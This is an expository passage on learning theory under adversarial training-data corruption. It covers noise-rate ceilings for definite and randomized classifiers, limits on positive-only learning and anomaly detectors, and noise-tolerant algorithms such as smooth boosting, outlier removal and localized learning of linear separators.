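The filter has to toss the coin again for every message. A learner that tosses once at the end of training and keeps the result has the same error on average, but its error is the full 10% after half of all training runs.

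At noise rate η, the adversary can create a tie on an input that makes up a share η/(1 − η) of honest traffic. A definite rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, may be wrong about all of it. A randomized rule need be wrong only half the time. It can't do better than that, because any bias towards "block" makes it worse when the true answer is "pass". The unavoidable error falls from η/(1 − η) to

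½ · η/(1 − η)

Setting this equal to ε and solving for η gives a new ceiling of 2ε/(1 + 2ε) when randomized predictions are allowed, which is 16.7% for a target error of 10%. Some texts give this formula as the limit for malicious noise, and others give ε/(1 + ε), which is the limit without randomized predictions.

The ceiling does not hold for randomized rules, although Kearns and Li remarked that all their results would. In their construction too, a filter that tosses a coin on the disputed inputs gets only half of them wrong, so it meets the target error whichever rule is true.

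A randomized rule is equivalent to one that reports a probability. Blanc compares it to a weather forecast, where a probability is more useful than a flat yes or no. Randomizing a mail filter is less attractive as a defense against a sender who can try again, because if the filter blocks a harmful message half the time, the sender needs two attempts on average to get it through.

A definite rule does worse than a randomized one only when particular inputs are common. In the example, one kind of message makes up the whole disputed 10%, so a definite rule must be right about all of it or wrong about all of it. Suppose the disputed 10% consisted of a thousand rare kinds instead. The learner could toss a coin for each kind in advance and fix the results as a definite rule, which would get about half of the disputed traffic wrong, whichever answer was true. Blanc shows that, in general, a learner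 can convert a randomized rule into a definite one with nearly the same error if no single input is common. The higher ceiling therefore also applies to ordinary classifiers when hardly any two examples in the data are alike.

It took a long time to find a practical way of reaching the halved error. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can beat it, and that a learner can approach it with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With twenty binary attributes, that means more than a million examples, and with two hundred, more than anyone could collect. With a sample proportional to d, they could reduce the error only to 6/7 of η/(1 − η). At a noise rate of one in eleven, that is 8.6%, compared with 10% for a definite rule and 5% for the best possible randomized one. They asked whether a sample of reasonable size could achieve the full reduction, and did not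 expect the question to be easy.

In April 2026, Blanc showed that it can, for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner's difficulty is that it doesn't know which examples are honest. Blanc's learner therefore allows for every rule in the class being the true one. For each rule c, it divides the sample into the examples that fit c and those that contradict it. If c is the true rule, all the contradicting examples must have come from the adversary. The learner then looks for a single randomized prediction that satisfies the following condition for every c at once:

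expected mistakes on the examples that fit c ≤ ½ · (number of examples that contradict c)

To see why this is enough, suppose the adversary supplies a share η of m examples. The true rule contradicts at most ηm of the m examples, so the prediction makes at most ηm/2 mistakes on the examples that fit the true rule. These include all (1 − η)m honest examples, so the error on honest examples is at most ½ · η/(1 − η).

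In the sample of 1,100 messages, the short and long rules each contradict 100 examples, so each allows 50 mistakes. Blocking every copy of the message 1100 makes no mistakes on the examples that fit the short rule, but 100 on those that fit the long one. Passing every copy makes 100 mistakes on the first set and none on the second. Tossing a coin makes 50 expected mistakes on each set, which just meets both conditions.

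With more than two rules, it isn't obvious that any prediction can satisfy all the conditions together. Blanc proves that one can, using von Neumann's minimax theorem. By the theorem, it is enough to find, for each possible weighting of the rules, a prediction that satisfies the conditions on average. This is much easier because the prediction can depend on the weights. The learner takes a weighted vote of the rules on each input and predicts the winning label with a probability somewhat higher than its share of the vote. For instance, if two thirds of the weight favors "block", the filter should block with a probability of at least 75%.

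The finished predictor is a weighted list of rules. For each message, it usually draws seven rules at random from the list and follows the majority, but with probability 3/19 it draws just one and follows that. Drawing five rules instead of seven would make the predictor respond too weakly to a narrow lead in the vote. The number is also kept small and fixed because a more flexible predictor could fit the sample well and still do badly on new messages.

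To build the list, the learner starts with any one rule, finds the rule whose condition the current prediction violates most, gives that rule some weight, and repeats. Blanc's original proof that this converges quickly was more improvised. A query to ChatGPT-5 suggested a connection to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimization method, and this simplified the proof.

The learner needs on the order of d/s² examples, where s is the excess error, the amount by which its error may exceed the minimum. (Blanc's paper writes ε for s.) For d = 20 and an excess of one percentage point, d/s² is 200,000, again ignoring the constant. A learner that settles for 0.51 times η/(1 − η), instead of exactly half, needs only about d/s examples, or 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. As with the approach to Kearns and Li's ceiling, the last small improvement requires most of the examples.

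To reach the minimum, a learner sometimes needs rules outside the original class, such as these majorities. Blanc proves that a learner that may only mix rules from the original class can't always reach it, even with unlimited data and a class of VC dimension 1. A learner that outputs a definite rule doesn't need to leave the class, because given enough data, the rule in the class with the fewest disagreements does as well as any definite rule can.

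### When the adversary can also replace honest examples

A nasty adversary can create a tie by corrupting fewer messages, because it can relabel honest ones. If 1,000 honest messages include 100 copies of 1100, it relabels 50 of them, which is 5% of the sample instead of 9.1%. Bshouty and colleagues proved that, in general, the best definite rule has a worst-case error of 2η, and that the minimum-disagreement rule attains it.

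A coin toss on the disputed messages would halve the error from 2η to η. Until 2026, no one knew whether randomized rules could always reach η under nasty noise. Blanc found that if they have to work for every input distribution, the lowest error they can guarantee is 3η/2.

An example with a noise rate of 5% shows where the additional error comes from. Suppose 1,000 honest messages include 50 of kind A, 50 of kind B, and 900 others that are all different. The adversary may change 50 messages, and it chooses those of kind A. It turns 49 of them into copies of B with the false label, and falsifies only the label of the last one.

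The learner now receives almost as many false labels for B as true ones, so it can do no better there than guess at random. This adds half of 5%, or 2.5 percentage points, to its error rate. It also receives one message of kind A, which looks no different from the 900 other single messages. Since those are all correctly labeled, the sensible choice is to trust the label of every single message, and the learner therefore gets every future message of kind A wrong. This adds another 5 percentage points, for a total error rate of 7.5%, or 3η/2.

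Blanc's learner for malicious noise never does worse than this, apart from the excess error. By the same condition as before, it makes at most ηm/2 mistakes in expectation on the examples the adversary left alone. At worst, it also misclassifies all ηm honest examples that the adversary replaced.

A learner that knows the input distribution can do better. In the example, it would detect that kind A, which should make up 5% of the traffic, has almost disappeared. It would then ignore the one remaining label and guess at random on A as well, which lowers the total error to 2.5% plus 2.5%, or η. Blanc proves that a learner can achieve an error of η, plus a small excess, for every class of finite VC dimension on any known distribution. For each rule, the learner estimates how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if that rule were true. The estimate includes both labels that contradict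 the rule and kinds of message that are more common than they should be. The learner then looks for a prediction whose error, measured against each rule, is no greater than the estimate for that rule. For the true rule, the estimate can't be much above η.

Instead of a complete description of the distribution, the learner can use a sample of unlabeled honest messages, of order d/s⁴ up to logarithmic factors. So it is worth keeping a batch of raw traffic where an intruder with access to the training set can't reach it, even if no one ever labels it, because it reduces from 1.5η to η the error that such an intruder can force.

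This is compatible with the earlier finding that nasty noise can be far harder than malicious noise on a known distribution, because that finding was about fast algorithms. Blanc's learner for known distributions may search through every possible prediction. Whether a fast learner can reach η is an open question, even if it is given a way to find minimum-disagreement rules.

If the nasty adversary can change only labels, randomized rules can achieve an error of η on any distribution, while definite rules can again achieve only 2η. The table gives the smallest error that a learner can guarantee with ample data, and the noise rate at which that error reaches 10%.

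| Noise | Type of rule | Smallest guaranteed error | Noise rate for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Definite | η/(1 − η) | 9.1% |
| Malicious | Randomized | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 16.7% |
| Nasty | Definite | 2η | 5.0% |
| Nasty | Randomized, any distribution | 3η/2 | 6.7% |
| Nasty | Randomized, known distribution | η | 10.0% |
| Nasty, labels only | Definite | 2η | 5.0% |
| Nasty, labels only | Randomized | η | 10.0% |

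With definite rules, the minimum-disagreement learner is the best choice in every case, so a designer doesn't have to know which kind of noise to expect. With randomized rules, the best learner depends on the noise, because Blanc proves that no single algorithm can reach the minimum error for both malicious noise and agnostic noise, which affects only labels. A designer who is unsure could reasonably use the malicious-noise learner. It is optimal against senders, and also against editors when the distribution is unknown. Against an adversary who changes only labels, its error is 3η/2, which is still below the 2η of the best definite rule.

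## Learning from only one kind of example

The limits so far apply to learners that see both messages to block and messages to pass, but some learners see only one kind. Valiant's conjunction algorithm, for instance, uses only messages marked "block". Kearns and Li were interested in such learners because they wanted to know how much information learning requires, and because in some applications examples of one kind are rare but the learned rule must still classify them correctly.

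In learning theory, positive examples are the inputs that a rule should pick out, and negative examples are the rest. For the mail filter, the positive examples are the messages to block. A positive-only learner trains only on positive examples, but it must still meet the target error on each kind.

Minimizing disagreements doesn't help when all the examples are positive, because a filter that blocks everything agrees with every one of them. The learner must instead choose a rule that covers nearly all its examples and little else. An adversary can therefore do harm by adding examples that the rule should exclude.

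The amount of harm depends on how many inputs the class of rules can leave out one at a time. Suppose there are t inputs and t rules, where each rule leaves out a different one of the inputs and covers the other t − 1, and all t rules cover one further input. Kearns and Li proved that a learner that sees only positive examples cannot tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(t − 1) for such a class if δ, the allowed probability of failure, is below 1/t.

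### Four rules and one sample

The mail filter's four attributes give t = 4. The four single-condition rules block a message if it has an attachment, if its sender is unknown, if it arrived at night, or if it contains a link. The message 0111 meets every condition except the first, so only the attachment rule does not cover it. The other three rules do not cover 1011, 1101 and 1110 respectively, and all four cover 1111.

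Suppose the target error is 10% and the attachment rule is true. Of the honest messages to block, 90% are 1111, and the rest are split equally among 1011, 1101 and 1110. The only message that should pass is 0111, and the adversary sends it at every opportunity. If 3,000 honest messages and 100 false ones arrive in the expected proportions, the learner receives 2,700 copies of 1111 and 100 copies of each of the other four.

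If the unknown-sender rule is true instead, the adversary sends 1011, and the totals are the same. The same goes for the other two rules. One of the four rare messages is false, but nothing in the sample shows which.

The learner can't block only 1111, because it would then miss three kinds of message that make up 10% of the honest positive traffic, and its error has to be below 10%. So it must block at least one of the rare messages. If it blocks the one that should pass, its error on negative messages is 100%, because that is the only negative message.

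For the proof, suppose again that the attachment rule is true. The learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it succeeds it blocks at least one of the three honest rare messages. So there is one of the three that it blocks with probability at least (1 − δ)/3. It blocks that message just as often when the message is the false one, because the data are the same. In that case it fails with probability at least (1 − δ)/3, which is more than δ if δ is below one quarter.

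With t rules, each honest rare message makes up a share ε/(t − 1) of the positive traffic. The adversary can match that when

η = (1 − η) · ε/(t − 1)

which gives a noise rate slightly below ε/(t − 1). In the example it is one in 31, or 3.2%, compared with a ceiling of 9.1% for learners that see both kinds of message.

### The cost of more attributes

The same construction works for conjunctions over v attributes, with one rule for each attribute, so the limit is ε/(v − 1). For v = 101 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1%, so about 100 false messages in a sample of 100,000 are enough to defeat the learner. A learner with both kinds of example is not certain to fail until about 9,100 are false. Restricting the filter to rules with one condition would not help, because the proof uses only such rules. For rules such as "A and B, or C and D", with up to k conditions in each group, the limit is on the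 order of ε/v^k.

More computing power would not help much either, because the learner lacks information that only negative examples could supply. The limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited time and data, and Valiant's fast algorithm for conjunctions already tolerates a noise rate on the order of ε/v.

Kearns and Li point out that the limit also holds for random classification noise, because every false example in the construction is an ordinary negative message that random mislabeling could have put among the positive ones. With both positive and negative examples, a fast algorithm can learn conjunctions at any random noise rate below one half, but with only positive examples, a rate of 0.1% can be too high.

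Because of its condition on δ, the theorem's limit does not cover every learner. A learner can pick one of the t rare messages at random, block it along with the common one, and pass the others. This keeps its error on positive messages just below ε, and it fails only if it picked the false message, which has probability 1/t. For t = 101 that is about 1%, so the theorem does not rule out a learner with δ = 5%. However, applying the theorem to just 19 of the 101 attributes gives such a learner a limit of ε/18, or 0.56%.

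Random guessing can be essential even when none of the data are corrupted. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) constructed a class of rules that a learner can learn from positive examples alone by guessing at random among the rules that fit them. No deterministic learner can do so if it has to choose a rule from the class.

Tossing a coin for each new message barely helps here, although it raised the two-sided ceiling from 9.1% to 16.7%. If the filter blocks each rare message with probability p, it misclassifies a share p of the negative messages, so p must be below ε. The filter therefore misses most of the honest rare messages. The adversary's construction still works if these honest rare messages make up a share ε/(1 − ε) of the positive traffic instead of ε, so the limit for v = 101 rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

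### Counting with one tally or two

Kearns and Li's clearest comparison uses symmetric functions, rules that depend only on how many attributes are present. For example, a filter that looks for 101 warning signs might block messages with either exactly 3 signs or more than 40. Because such a rule can cover every possible count except any chosen one, the positive-only limit is again ε/(v − 1).

A simple positive-only algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit. It draws m messages to block and tallies how many have no signs, one sign, two signs, and so on. The finished filter blocks messages with a given number of signs if that number's tally is at least

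(ε/4v) · m

Even if every tally falls short of this threshold, the filter contradicts only about ε/4 of its sample, low enough to keep its error on positive messages below ε. If the filter should pass messages with a given number of signs, only bad examples can add to that number's tally. When η is at most ε/(8v), they bring the tally to at most half the threshold on average, and a large sample makes it very unlikely that the tally reaches the threshold by chance. For v = 101, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm tolerates 0.012% noise and needs about 200,000 messages.

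With both kinds of example, the algorithm keeps a second set of tallies for messages that should pass. It blocks messages with a given number of signs if the "block" tally for that number is at least as high as the "pass" tally, so it needs no threshold. At each number of signs, the filter contradicts only the examples in the smaller tally. Honest examples with the same number of signs all fall in the same tally, so the other tally contains only bad examples. The smaller tally therefore can't exceed the number of bad examples with that many signs. Across all numbers of signs, the filter contradicts no more examples than the adversary supplied.

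This algorithm tolerates a noise rate of ε/8, or 1.25%, however many attributes there are, which is about a hundred times the previous rate. Kearns and Li's sample-size formula gives only about 17,900 messages of each kind. With two sets of tallies, the adversary has to outnumber honest messages that carry the opposite label, whereas with one set it has to match only the rarest messages that the filter must block.

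### Detectors that train on normal traffic

An anomaly detector usually trains only on normal traffic, so it is like a positive-only learner. The positive examples are normal inputs, which the detector should accept, and the negative examples are attacks. Ben-David and colleagues similarly describe detecting out-of-distribution inputs as learning from positive examples. But Kearns and Li did not write about anomaly detectors, so applying their limit to poisoned detectors is an inference, which may fail if the detectors don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

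Requiring low error on both kinds of example suits attack detection well. An operator wants few false alarms and few missed attacks, and when attacks are rare, a detector can miss many of them and still have a low average error.

The worst-case distribution in the proof partly fits a detector. All the negative inputs are of one kind, and the adversary plants that same kind in the training data. This is quite realistic, because the attacker chooses both the poison and the later attack. The proof also needs normal traffic to contain many rare kinds of input, none more common than the poison. That may hold for a busy network but not for a machine that does one job.

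*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that many classes that are unlearnable from positive examples in the worst case become learnable when the distribution of inputs is restricted. The learner receives honest positive examples and a second, unlabeled sample from a reference distribution. In the simplest version, no set of inputs may be more than a fixed number of times as likely under the true distribution as under the reference distribution. The learner can then learn every class of finite VC dimension. Recorded traffic could serve as the reference sample, even if half of it were irrelevant, but it would have to include the kinds of attack that come later. The result also gives no tolerable noise rate, because the paper assumes that the positive examples are honest.

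The limit also applies to the centroid detector, because t can be large even when the accepted region is always a ball of fixed radius. An example is a space with 101 dimensions and one point at distance 1 from the origin along each axis. For any one axis, a ball of radius 1.5 centred at distance 1 in the opposite direction leaves out that axis's point, which is 2 away from the centre, but covers the other hundred points, which are 1.41 away, and the origin. So t is at least 101, and a learner that has to find the right ball from normal points alone is subject to the 0.1% limit.

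For some shapes, t has no upper limit. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) uses a count called the one-centered star number, which differs from t by at most one. This number is infinite for half-planes, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from any number of others. No learner can learn half-planes from positive examples alone, even without noise.

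The centroid detector doesn't search for the right ball. It uses the one around the mean, which in the 101-dimensional example is close to the origin. The detector then accepts all 101 points, including the attack, without any poisoning. It works only if normal traffic is compact and attacks lie well outside it. In that case it can withstand much more than 0.1%. If an attacker supplies a share η of the points for a single round of training, all within a radius r of the honest mean, the mean moves by at most ηr, regardless of the number of dimensions. (Repeated retraining lets such shifts add up.)

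ε/(v − 1) is therefore not a usable estimate for a centroid detector, but the ambiguity behind it still matters for detectors that learn finer distinctions. For example, if a detector must accept a hundred unrelated kinds of rare input that together make up 10% of normal traffic, an attacker can make an exploit look like one of them by poisoning about 0.1% of the training data.

### Whether labeled attacks would help

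In the mail example with four rules, one honest negative message would be enough to identify the right rule, because only one kind of message should pass. For symmetric functions, negative examples increase the tolerable noise rate about a hundredfold. *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziai, 2019) adds practical support, citing research in which very few labeled examples greatly improved anomaly detection. It also notes that large numbers of labeled examples are too expensive to collect and become obsolete as new attacks appear.

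The theory assumes a fixed distribution of negative inputs, which is a serious problem because attacks change over time. Valiant remarked that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but that he would rather not discuss that of non-elephants. The distribution of future attacks is similarly hard to specify.

When used as a detector, the two-tally algorithm can miss new attacks. It accepts an input if the "normal" tally is at least as high as the "attack" tally. If a new attack has a number of signs that appears in neither sample, both tallies are zero and the detector accepts it. The designer could count ties as attacks, but then a single planted "normal" example with the same number of signs would get the attack accepted. Preventing that requires a threshold, which leaves the detector with only the positive-only algorithm's weak guarantee against new attacks.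 Labeled attacks therefore protect the detector mainly against poisoning meant to get known attacks accepted.

Designers can also generate artificial attacks. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the first theoretical guarantee for anomaly detection that uses known anomalies, and relies on synthetic ones to cover regions where data are sparse. Synthetic anomalies can correct a detector's tendency to accept any input absent from its training data, but it is less clear that they defend against poisoning. In the tally algorithm, adding the same number of synthetic attacks everywhere is equivalent to setting a threshold.

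It might be more useful to let the detector query inputs it chooses. Hanneke and colleagues proved that half-planes, and their equivalents in higher dimensions, become learnable from positive examples if the learner can also query whether particular points are positive. In the plane, the learner draws triangles around its sample and queries their corners. If all three corners of a triangle are positive, so is everything inside it. The result assumes uncorrupted examples, and the algorithm for higher dimensions is not fast. But a security team could answer the queries by running the inputs on an isolated machine, where an attacker who can only send traffic cannot influence the answers.

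## What fast algorithms can tolerate

Minimizing disagreements lets a learner tolerate a noise rate close to the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε), but the obvious method is to try every rule in the class. A computer can check the 3.5 billion conjunctions over twenty attributes, but over a hundred attributes there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many for any computer to check. Some classes, such as symmetric functions with their two tallies, allow a shortcut. For most others, the known fast algorithms either tolerate much less noise than the slow ones or assume something about the honest data.

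Kearns and Li showed that learning quickly under malicious noise is about as hard as approximately minimizing disagreements with the sample, at least when the learner has to pick its rule from the class. If a fast algorithm always finds a rule with at most r times the fewest possible disagreements, it can learn the class at a noise rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, anyone with a fast learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r can use it to find a rule with at most 2r times the fewest disagreements on any sample.

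### Conjunctions and set cover

For conjunctions, minimizing disagreements is closely related to an optimization problem called set cover. Each set has a weight, and the task is to choose sets that together contain every element while keeping their total weight as small as possible. For example, a town might want the cheapest group of fire stations that puts every street within reach of one.

In the mail filter, the elements are the messages marked "pass" and the sets are the possible conditions. The condition "attachment" covers every "pass" message without an attachment, because any rule with that condition lets those messages through. Its weight is the number of "block" messages without an attachment, which the rule would wrongly let through.

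Suppose the sample has 1,200 messages marked "pass", 100 of each of the twelve kinds that should pass, and 1,000 marked "block". Thirty of the "block" labels are false, ten on messages with no attachment and twenty on messages from known senders. Then "attachment" covers 800 "pass" messages and conflicts with 10 "block" labels, and "unknown sender" covers 800 and conflicts with 20. "Night" covers 600 but conflicts with about 500, because half of the messages that the filter should block arrive by day. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the condition with the fewest conflicts per newly covered message. It picks "attachment", then "unknown sender", which covers the remaining 400, and stops at the true rule. Valiant's 1984 algorithm would have removed both conditions.

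The greedy algorithm is fast, but it can pay up to about ln m times the lowest price, where m is the number of elements. Kearns and Li changed it to stop once it has covered all but a share ε/2 of the messages marked "pass", because some of those labels may be false as well. If the true rule has at most k conditions, the resulting learner tolerates a noise rate on the order of

ε / (k · log(k · log(v)/ε))

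Valiant's noise-tolerant algorithm tolerates a malicious noise rate only on the order of ε/v, where v is the number of attributes. With 1,000 attributes, five of them relevant, and ε = 0.1, this rate is 0.01%, compared with 0.34% for the other expression, ignoring constants in both.

Kearns and Li also used the connection in the other direction, to show that learning is hard. They turn any set cover problem into a training sample with one attribute for each set. A fast learner that always outputs a conjunction and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r would then find a cover whose total weight is at most 2r times the minimum. When they published, no known fast algorithm did substantially better than the greedy one, and complexity theorists have since proved that none can unless P = NP. If P ≠ NP, such a learner therefore can't tolerate a noise rate above the order of ε/log v.

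Servedio's survey calls a learner proper if it always outputs a rule from the class it is learning. The set cover argument applies only to proper learners, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that learns a conjunction but outputs, say, a weighted vote.

### Rerunning an ordinary learner

Kearns and Li also found a way to make any learner designed for clean data tolerate some malicious noise. Let s be the number of examples the learner needs to reach an error of ε/8 at least half the time. The method runs the learner many times, each time on s fresh examples. Most of these samples contain bad examples, and the rules learned from them may be worthless. Occasionally a sample contains none, and the learner works as designed. The method then tests all the rules on another sample and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest examples.

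The test sample contains bad examples too, but if η is at most ε/8, there are too few of them to make a bad rule test as well as a good one. The reason is the same as in the guarantee for noise rates below ε/4.

A sample of s examples is clean with probability (1 − η)^s. Kearns and Li let the noise rate go up to

η = ln(s)/s

For s = 1,000 that is 0.7%, so a typical sample contains about seven bad examples. Their proof assumes only that a sample is clean with probability at least 1/s², or one in a million, and that half of the clean runs succeed. This leads to

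2s² · ln(3/δ)

runs, or about 8 million for δ = 0.05. The assumption is very cautious. The actual chance of a clean sample is about one in 1,000, so roughly 8,400 runs would be enough. Testing is cheap by comparison, because the size of the test sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Even for 8 million rules and ε = 6%, it takes about 8,000 examples of each kind. (A noise rate of 0.7% needs a target error of at least 5.5%, because η can't exceed ε/8.)

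At a target error of ε = 6%, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to learn conjunctions over six attributes. There are only 729 such conjunctions, so trying them all is easier than using this method and tolerates more noise. The method becomes worthwhile when the class is too large to search. With a hundred attributes, the sample size s is about 14,700 and the method needs about 120,000 runs, which is feasible, but it tolerates a noise rate of only 0.065%, compared with a ceiling of 5.7% for this target error.

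The tolerance is so low because a single bad example can spoil a run. Any learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension, so this method can tolerate a noise rate of at most order (ε/d) · ln(d/ε). For conjunctions, that improves on Valiant's rate by only a logarithmic factor. To do much better, an algorithm has to work even when every sample contains some bad examples.

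### Boosting with capped weights

Boosting combines many rules that are each only slightly better than guessing into one accurate rule. It runs a weak learner repeatedly on the same m examples, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. The final rule is a vote among these rules.

Boosting gives more weight to examples whose labels earlier rules failed to predict, which is dangerous when some labels are false. A rule close to the truth disagrees with a false label, so the algorithm keeps raising that example's weight until later rules are fitted largely to the bad data. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can do badly on noisy data, and Thomas Dietterich suggested in 2000 that this was the reason.

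Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, proposed limiting how much weight a boosting algorithm can give any one example. Suppose a weak learner can tolerate 10% bad examples and the noise rate is 1%. If the algorithm may give one example twenty times its equal share of the weight, the bad examples could end up with 20% of the total, and the weak learner may fail. If the limit is ten times, they can never have more than 10%.

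His algorithm, SmoothBoost, gives each example a raw weight between 0 and 1. The raw weight stays at 1 while the rules so far have done poorly on that example, and shrinks as they do better. The weak learner receives the raw weights divided by their total. SmoothBoost stops when the total falls below κm, where κ is the share of the m training examples that the final vote is allowed to get wrong. Until then, no example has more than 1/(κm) of the weight. When the algorithm stops, every example that the vote gets wrong still has a raw weight of 1, so there are fewer than κm of them.

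The limit makes boosting slower, since the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/κ, whereas AdaBoost's grows only with log(1/κ). Servedio proved that the limit can't be much stricter, because a boosting algorithm with a limit 64 times lower could be used to learn at a noise rate of 2ε, which is above the ceiling.

### Linear separators with a margin

Servedio used SmoothBoost to learn linear separators, which have since become the main test case for fast learning under malicious noise. A linear separator multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the products and classifies the example by the sign of the sum. In the plane, its boundary is a straight line. The results below are mostly for boundaries through the origin.

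Linear programming quickly finds a separator when the data is clean, but when the data is noisy, finding the one that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-hard. For many years, known fast algorithms tolerated noise rates near ε/v when the honest data could follow any distribution, which is about what rerunning achieves. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) notes that for decades it was unknown whether a fast algorithm could reach the optimal rate. Researchers made progress by assuming more about the honest data.

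One such assumption is a margin. If the data are scaled so that every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, the honest data have margin γ when none of them lies closer than γ to the true boundary. Servedio's weak learner reflects each negative example through the origin and then averages all the points to get the direction of the separator. Each honest example adds at least γ in the true direction, while a bad one can subtract as much as 1, so the weak learner works as long as bad examples have less than about a fraction γ of the weight. Smooth boosting can multiply their share by about 1/ε, so the noise rate must be below a limit on the order of εγ.

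Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, raised this to the order of εγ√log(1/γ). Their weak learner draws about log(1/γ) separators at random and takes a majority vote. It does this many times and keeps the vote that makes the fewest errors on the weighted data. The adversary can influence which vote the learner keeps, but not how the learner draws the separators. For γ = 0.01, the improvement is only about a factor of two.

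Their second result is more relevant to practice, because it covers methods in everyday use. Since disagreements are hard to minimize, most programs minimize a convex loss instead, a penalty with no false minima for the search to get stuck in. A common choice is the hinge loss. If a separator gives an example the total z, and the label is y = 1 or −1, the loss is

max(0, 1 − yz)

Some learning methods minimize a penalty that is zero for answers that are right by a wide enough margin and large for answers that are far wrong. Long and Servedio proved that such methods can fail at a noise rate of 16εγ.

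The example needs only two dimensions. Let ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. All honest examples are positive, with 80% of them at the point (0, 1) and 20% very close to (0.01, 0). The adversary puts half of its examples at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and labels them all negative. The points (0.01, 0) and (1, 0) lie in the same direction from the origin, so any separator must give them the same label. If the adversary controls 0.4% of the data, a learner that counts disagreements compares 20% honest examples with 0.2% malicious ones in that direction and correctly chooses the positive label.

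A convex loss also depends on distance. The honest examples near (0.01, 0) pull the first weight up with a force of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, while the adversary's examples at (1, 0) pull it down with a force of 0.002 × 1. With slightly more than 0.4% of the data, the adversary makes the weight negative, and the learner misclassifies 20% of honest inputs. (The theorem's figure is 1.6% because it allows for random variation in the sample.) Adding a standard penalty on large weights doesn't help.

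### Removing outliers

The adversary in this example succeeds by placing bad data where it shifts the learner's result the most. If the rough distribution of honest data is known, a learner can look for such bad data and remove it. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, first worked this out for inputs distributed uniformly over a v-dimensional ball. For this purpose, one can scale every input to length 1.

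Without outlier removal, a small fraction of malicious examples can overwhelm averaging in high dimensions. In v = 10,000 dimensions, the honest examples point in so many directions that their average has a length of only about 0.8/√v, or 0.008. If the adversary controls 1% of the sample and puts all its examples at one point, they contribute 0.01 in a direction of its choice, which is more than the honest 99% contribute in the true direction. Consistent with this, earlier work had shown that plain averaging tolerates a malicious noise rate on the order of ε/√v.

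But bad examples that all pull the same way are conspicuous. In any given direction, the squared length of an honest example averages 1/v, or 0.0001. The adversary's 1% adds 0.01 to the average for the whole sample, a hundred times as much. The algorithm therefore does the following with its m examples:

1. Find the direction in which the average squared length is greatest.
2. If that average is below 10 ln(m)/v, stop removing and go to step 4.
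3. Otherwise, remove every example whose squared length in that direction is at least 10 ln(m)/v, and return to step 1.
4. Average the remaining examples to get the separator.

With high probability, each round removes at least 4m ln(m)/v bad examples and at most 6v ln(m) honest ones, so very few honest examples are lost if m is much larger than v².

The adversary can avoid removal by scattering its examples, but then they partly cancel. Once no direction has an average above the limit, a share η of bad examples can shift the overall average by at most about √(η ln(m)/v). The honest average has a length of about 1/√v. Dividing the shift by this length gives √(η ln m), and the error is proportional to that. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires a noise rate on the order of

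ε²/log(v/ε)

The tolerable noise rate now depends on the dimension v only through a logarithm, but the extra factor of ε lowers it considerably. A simpler, earlier method, which removes examples that are suspiciously close together, already tolerated a rate of about ε/v^(1/4). Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 the newer rate is higher only above about 100 million dimensions.

Klivans and colleagues extended the method to isotropic log-concave distributions. These include bell curves and uniform distributions over convex shapes, rescaled so that the mean is zero and the spread is equal in every direction. They exclude data with several separate clusters or many extreme values. For these distributions, averaging the examples left after outlier removal gives only a weak rule, so the algorithm adds smooth boosting. The tolerable noise rate falls to the order of ε³/log²(v/ε), because boosting can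 magnify the share of bad examples.

### Narrowing to a band around the boundary

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm that tolerates a malicious noise rate of order ε for every isotropic log-concave distribution, in any dimension. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even when the inputs are uniform.

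Their algorithm starts with a rough separator and improves it in about log₂(1/ε) rounds, or seven for a target error of 1%. In each round, it draws new examples and keeps only those in a band around the current boundary. The separators still under consideration are close to the current one, so they classify inputs outside the band in nearly the same way. The next separator can have a fairly high error rate inside the band because only a small share of inputs fall there. Each round reduces the overall error by a constant factor, so the next band can be narrower.

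An adversary who knows this will put all its examples in the band. If the last band holds 2% of honest inputs and the adversary controls 0.1% of the data, it can supply about 5% of the examples there. In general, the last band holds a share of honest inputs proportional to ε, so the adversary's share of the examples there is on the order of η/ε. The algorithm works only if the adversary's share stays below some constant, so it tolerates a noise rate η proportional to ε.

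Within the band, the algorithm minimizes a hinge loss scaled to the band's width. The loss is still vulnerable to a false example that lies near the boundary but extremely far out along it, because a slight tilt of the separator changes that example's loss enormously. So before each minimization, the algorithm gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 that meets two conditions:

- The total weight removed is only a small share of the sample.
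- In every direction close to that of the current separator, the weighted average squared length is no more than honest examples in the band would produce.

Suitable weights exist, because giving every honest example a weight of 1 and every bad one a weight of 0 would meet both conditions. The algorithm can't find those weights, since it doesn't know which examples are bad. But any weights that meet the conditions limit the damage enough, and the algorithm can find some quickly by linear programming. The second condition is stricter than the test of Klivans and colleagues because honest examples in the narrow band barely vary in the relevant directions, which makes it much harder for the adversary to hide bad examples.

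Narrowing also reduces the number of labels needed, because the algorithm uses labels only for examples inside the band. That number grows with a power of log(1/ε) rather than of 1/ε. Later researchers extended the order-ε rate to nasty noise and to boundaries that don't pass through the origin.

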